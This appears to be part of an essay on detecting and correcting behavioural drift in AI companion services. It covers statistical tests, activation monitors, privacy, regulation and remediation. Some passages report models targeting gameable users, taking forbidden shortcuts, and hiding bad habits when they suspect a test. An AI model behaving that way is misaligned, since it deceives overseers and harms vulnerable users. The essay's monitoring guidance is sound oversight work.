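Suppose a companion service has many users, and 5% of conversations contain an alarmed reply. Drift then raises this to 60% for 2% of users, the same share of gameable users that a model learned to single out in the approval training experiments. The new overall rate is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60% = 6.1%

To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing it) at the 5% significance level, the provider needs roughly this many conversations from before the change, and as many from after it:

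n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 5% to 6.1%, n is about 6,800 conversations if each comes from a different user. If each user contributes ten, n is about 10,300, because conversations with the same companion tend to be alike. Even if the provider detected the rise, it could easily dismiss 1.1 percentage points as unimportant.

Finding the affected group is harder than detecting the rise within it. The rise in that group is from 5% to 60%, so roughly ten conversations before and ten after are enough to detect it. (The formula gives eight, but it is unreliable for such small samples, and an exact test needs about 13.)

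A provider can monitor for drift by scoring ten conversations from every user and flagging anyone whose companion expressed alarm in at least four. Among 10,000 users, this would catch about 189 of the 200 affected and wrongly flag about ten others. The provider would have to score 100,000 conversations, so a model would have to do the scoring. Real companions vary more than in this example. Some may have expressed alarm in 30% of conversations from the first day, so the provider should compare each companion with its own early record.

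### Tracking change from week to week

The rule of four in ten works well for a sudden jump but poorly for a slow rise. A running total, which factories have long used to notice when a machine gradually goes out of adjustment, is better for that. Let x_w be the number of alarmed conversations among the ten scored in week w. The total starts at 0 and changes each week by

C_w = max(0, C_{w−1} + x_w − 1)

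An unchanged companion has an average of 0.5 alarmed conversations a week, so its total usually falls back to 0. The system flags the companion when the total reaches 4. The table gives the average number of weeks before each rule flags a companion:

| Share of conversations that are alarmed | Four in ten in a single week | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | About 970 | About 910 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 4.4 |
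| 60% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The two rules raise false alarms about equally often, but the running total detects a moderate change in about half the time the other rule takes. With 10,000 companions, either rule would still produce more than 500 false alarms a year, so a flag should lead to a replay test before anyone changes the companion.

The dates of the flags can also help identify the cause of drift. If hundreds of companions change in the same week, a model update is a more likely cause than hundreds of separate memories.

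### Other reasons a companion might change

A new model may also use memory differently, so an update and a memory can have a larger effect together than separately. The provider can test this by saving the old model and an old copy of the memory, then replaying the same messages with every combination. With invented rates of alarm:

| | Memory from January | Memory from June |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 5% | 25% |
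| June's model | 8% | 45% |

The update alone adds 3 points and the new memories alone add 20, but together they add 40, so the other 17 points come from their interaction. A provider that tested the new model only with empty accounts would expect almost no change.

The effects of the user's mood are hard to separate from drift. Replaying fixed messages keeps the user's current mood out of the test, but the companion's memory still contains notes from the user's bad months, which may justify an alarmed reply. A reviewer therefore needs to know what happened in the user's life as well as how the companion responded.

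Unhappy users may also leave, which raises the average satisfaction of those who remain. Suppose 500 users rate a companion 3 out of 5 and another 500 rate it 4, for an average of 3.5. If 200 of the less satisfied users leave, the average rises to about 3.6, although nobody's rating has improved. The provider should keep counting the last ratings of users who leave and ask them why they left.

The log should record each user request for a new style, with its date, because a request to "be more dramatic" can explain six months of drama only if it came first. The provider can also replay messages with the request deleted from memory. If the companion goes back to its old style, it was following the request. Otherwise, something else is maintaining the dramatic style.

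### Measuring whether the user is better off

None of these tests shows whether a change was harmful. The provider also needs measures that don't depend on how the user feels just after a reply:

- how much time the user spends with other people
- loneliness and sleep, measured monthly with the same questions
- whether users who say they want to stop for the day can do so
- whether users who acted on a companion's advice still think, weeks later, that it was good advice
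- which style the user prefers when shown an old and a new reply to the same message, without being told which is which

The last measure still depends on preferences that the companion may have altered, so it should not be the only one. The first two avoid that problem, but other things in the user's life also affect them, so they can't show that a particular companion harmed a user.

Memory resets may work as a test for drift in groups of users. A provider could offer a reset to a random half of the users whose companions it had flagged, then compare the two halves. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect like those found in month-long chatbot trials, would take about 1,570 people in each half. A small company would not have enough flagged users, but several companies could pool their results.

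### Measuring the model's internal state

A provider with access to the model's weights can also look for drift before it is obvious in the text. Kirk and colleagues made a model warmer by adding a steering vector, v, to its internal state, h. A monitor can use the same kind of vector only to take a measurement:

reading = (h · v) / |v|

The monitor's reading is high when the model's internal state points in a chosen direction, v. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other personas. In its tests, GPT-5 played the user in conversations with Qwen 3 32B, with 100 conversations for each kind of topic. Qwen stayed within the range of its assistant persona during coding and writing conversations, but it moved furthest from that persona when the simulated user was working through emotional issues or discussing philosophical questions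 about AI.

These are typical topics for a companion, so the method may be useful where drift is most likely. For the same reason, a provider that used coding conversations as the baseline would get many false alarms. A companion that plays an affectionate friend is supposed to differ from the default assistant, so the provider should compare the companion's readings with its earlier readings on similar topics. A reading alone can't show that a user's reactions caused the change. In these simulations, the shift happened within a single conversation, with no stored memories from earlier ones.

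### Models that suspect a test

A companion may behave differently if the model detects signs of a test, but the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one had opposite effects.

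A more recent result suggests that models do not always look worse in tests. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers one artificial environment, but a newer model might hide a bad habit from an obvious test.

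Anthropic looks for signs that its models suspect they are being tested, both inside the models and in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 received a score indicating that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice, up from 35% for the earlier Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not report how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

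The simplest way to keep a companion from recognizing a test is to replay messages from the user's own past conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones, while it classified nearly all traditional test material as tests. The memory conditions could still make a test recognizable, because a message about a user's sister would look strange beside a stranger's memories. The provider should therefore choose messages that make sense under every condition.

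### The privacy costs

Drift monitoring needs more sensitive data than most safety testing. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, removed identifying information and reported only totals. A drift monitor can also remove names, but it has to link one person's conversations over months because it looks for changes within that person's account. Details about someone's family, job and illnesses in those conversations can identify them even without a name.

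The log could cause harm. A record of which replies made someone cry, come back or spend more could be used to manipulate that person. The provider could also use it as a reward signal, which would turn memory drift into deliberate training for engagement. The team that trains and ranks the model should therefore not have access to the log.

Some of these privacy risks are avoidable. The system could label each exchange soon after it happens, then delete the extra copy of the text and keep only the label. It could calculate the weekly total on the user's phone and send the provider only a flag. Tests with swapped memories could use volunteers or invented users, so that no user's private information appears in a reply written for someone else's account. But the replay with a newly selected memory needs the full text, including exchanges that the companion had discarded. A reasonable compromise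 is to keep full logs for volunteers and only labels for everyone else, although the volunteers may be less attached to their companions than the people most at risk.

Outside auditors have less access, but OpenAI found that they could replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations, with an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. A public collection doesn't include a companion's memory, so an auditor checking for drift would have to recruit users willing to share their companion's memory.

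### What the law requires providers to monitor

China's rules on AI services with continuing emotional interaction came into force on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must monitor safety throughout the life of the service, promptly find and correct systematic errors, and keep logs. They may not cater to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages real relationships.

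If a user has extreme mood swings, the provider's service must also produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, it must remind them prominently that the content comes from an AI. Providers must also remind every user about usage time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder under the duties towards dependent users, but the article in the rules does not limit it to them.

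A provider must do a safety assessment when it launches a service, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers matters such as crisis handling, time spent and complaints. No listed item explicitly covers changes in how a companion behaves towards a particular user, though such drift could count as a systematic error. A provider could also meet the duty to calm distressed users while the companion learned from its memory system that distress gets a response.

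The rules help protect privacy by letting users copy and delete their chat records and by requiring providers to get separate consent before training models on sensitive conversations. They also complicate auditing, because providers generally need a user's consent before giving conversations to a third party, which would include most outside auditors.

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), is narrower. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in danger to crisis services. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made and describe their protocols. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its "adaptive" responses, but it doesn't require anyone to check how those responses adapt, and it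 has no provision on measuring dependence.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the law required regular third-party audits and a public summary of the findings. The enacted law requires neither. The audits would have concerned suicide and self-harm, so a companion that became more possessive every month could have passed them.

### What to do when a companion has drifted

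The mildest response is to stop using emotional reactions to decide what the system stores and retrieves. This keeps the storage rule from adding to the problem, but the old memories would still influence the companion. The provider could then hide suspect memories from the model without deleting them and replay the same messages. If the companion returns to how it behaved before the drift, the hidden memories were causing it. Hiding memories one at a time may fail when two have the same effect, so the provider should also hide them in groups, as Yang and colleagues' work on duplicate memories suggests.

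Rolling the whole memory back to an earlier date is faster but loses more. If a user's father died in May and the provider restores the memory from April, the companion may ask how the father is. The provider should carry over facts and explicit requests from after the restore date, but leave out notes on how to get a reaction from the user. It should also remove the old conversations that the system could use to write the same notes again. Repeating the replay test after a few weeks would show whether the habit had come back.

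Rolling back a companion's memory won't help if a model update caused the drift. It may also hurt the user, since someone who has relied on an alarmed, attentive companion for a year may feel rejected if it suddenly becomes calm. Unless there is immediate danger, the provider should explain what it found, show the user examples of the old and new styles, and let them choose which personal memories to keep.

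In serious cases, such as a companion that encourages self-harm or threatens a user who tries to leave, the provider should intervene without waiting to find the cause. It could turn off memory for that account or suspend the companion, and it should make sure the user can reach a person for help. China's rules require providers that discover a major safety risk to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service, and to keep the relevant records. Those records should include a copy of the memory from before the intervention, so that someone can later test whether the memory caused the behavior. If the user asks for deletion, the provider should explain why it wants to keep that copy and ask for permission, unless the law requires it to keep the records.
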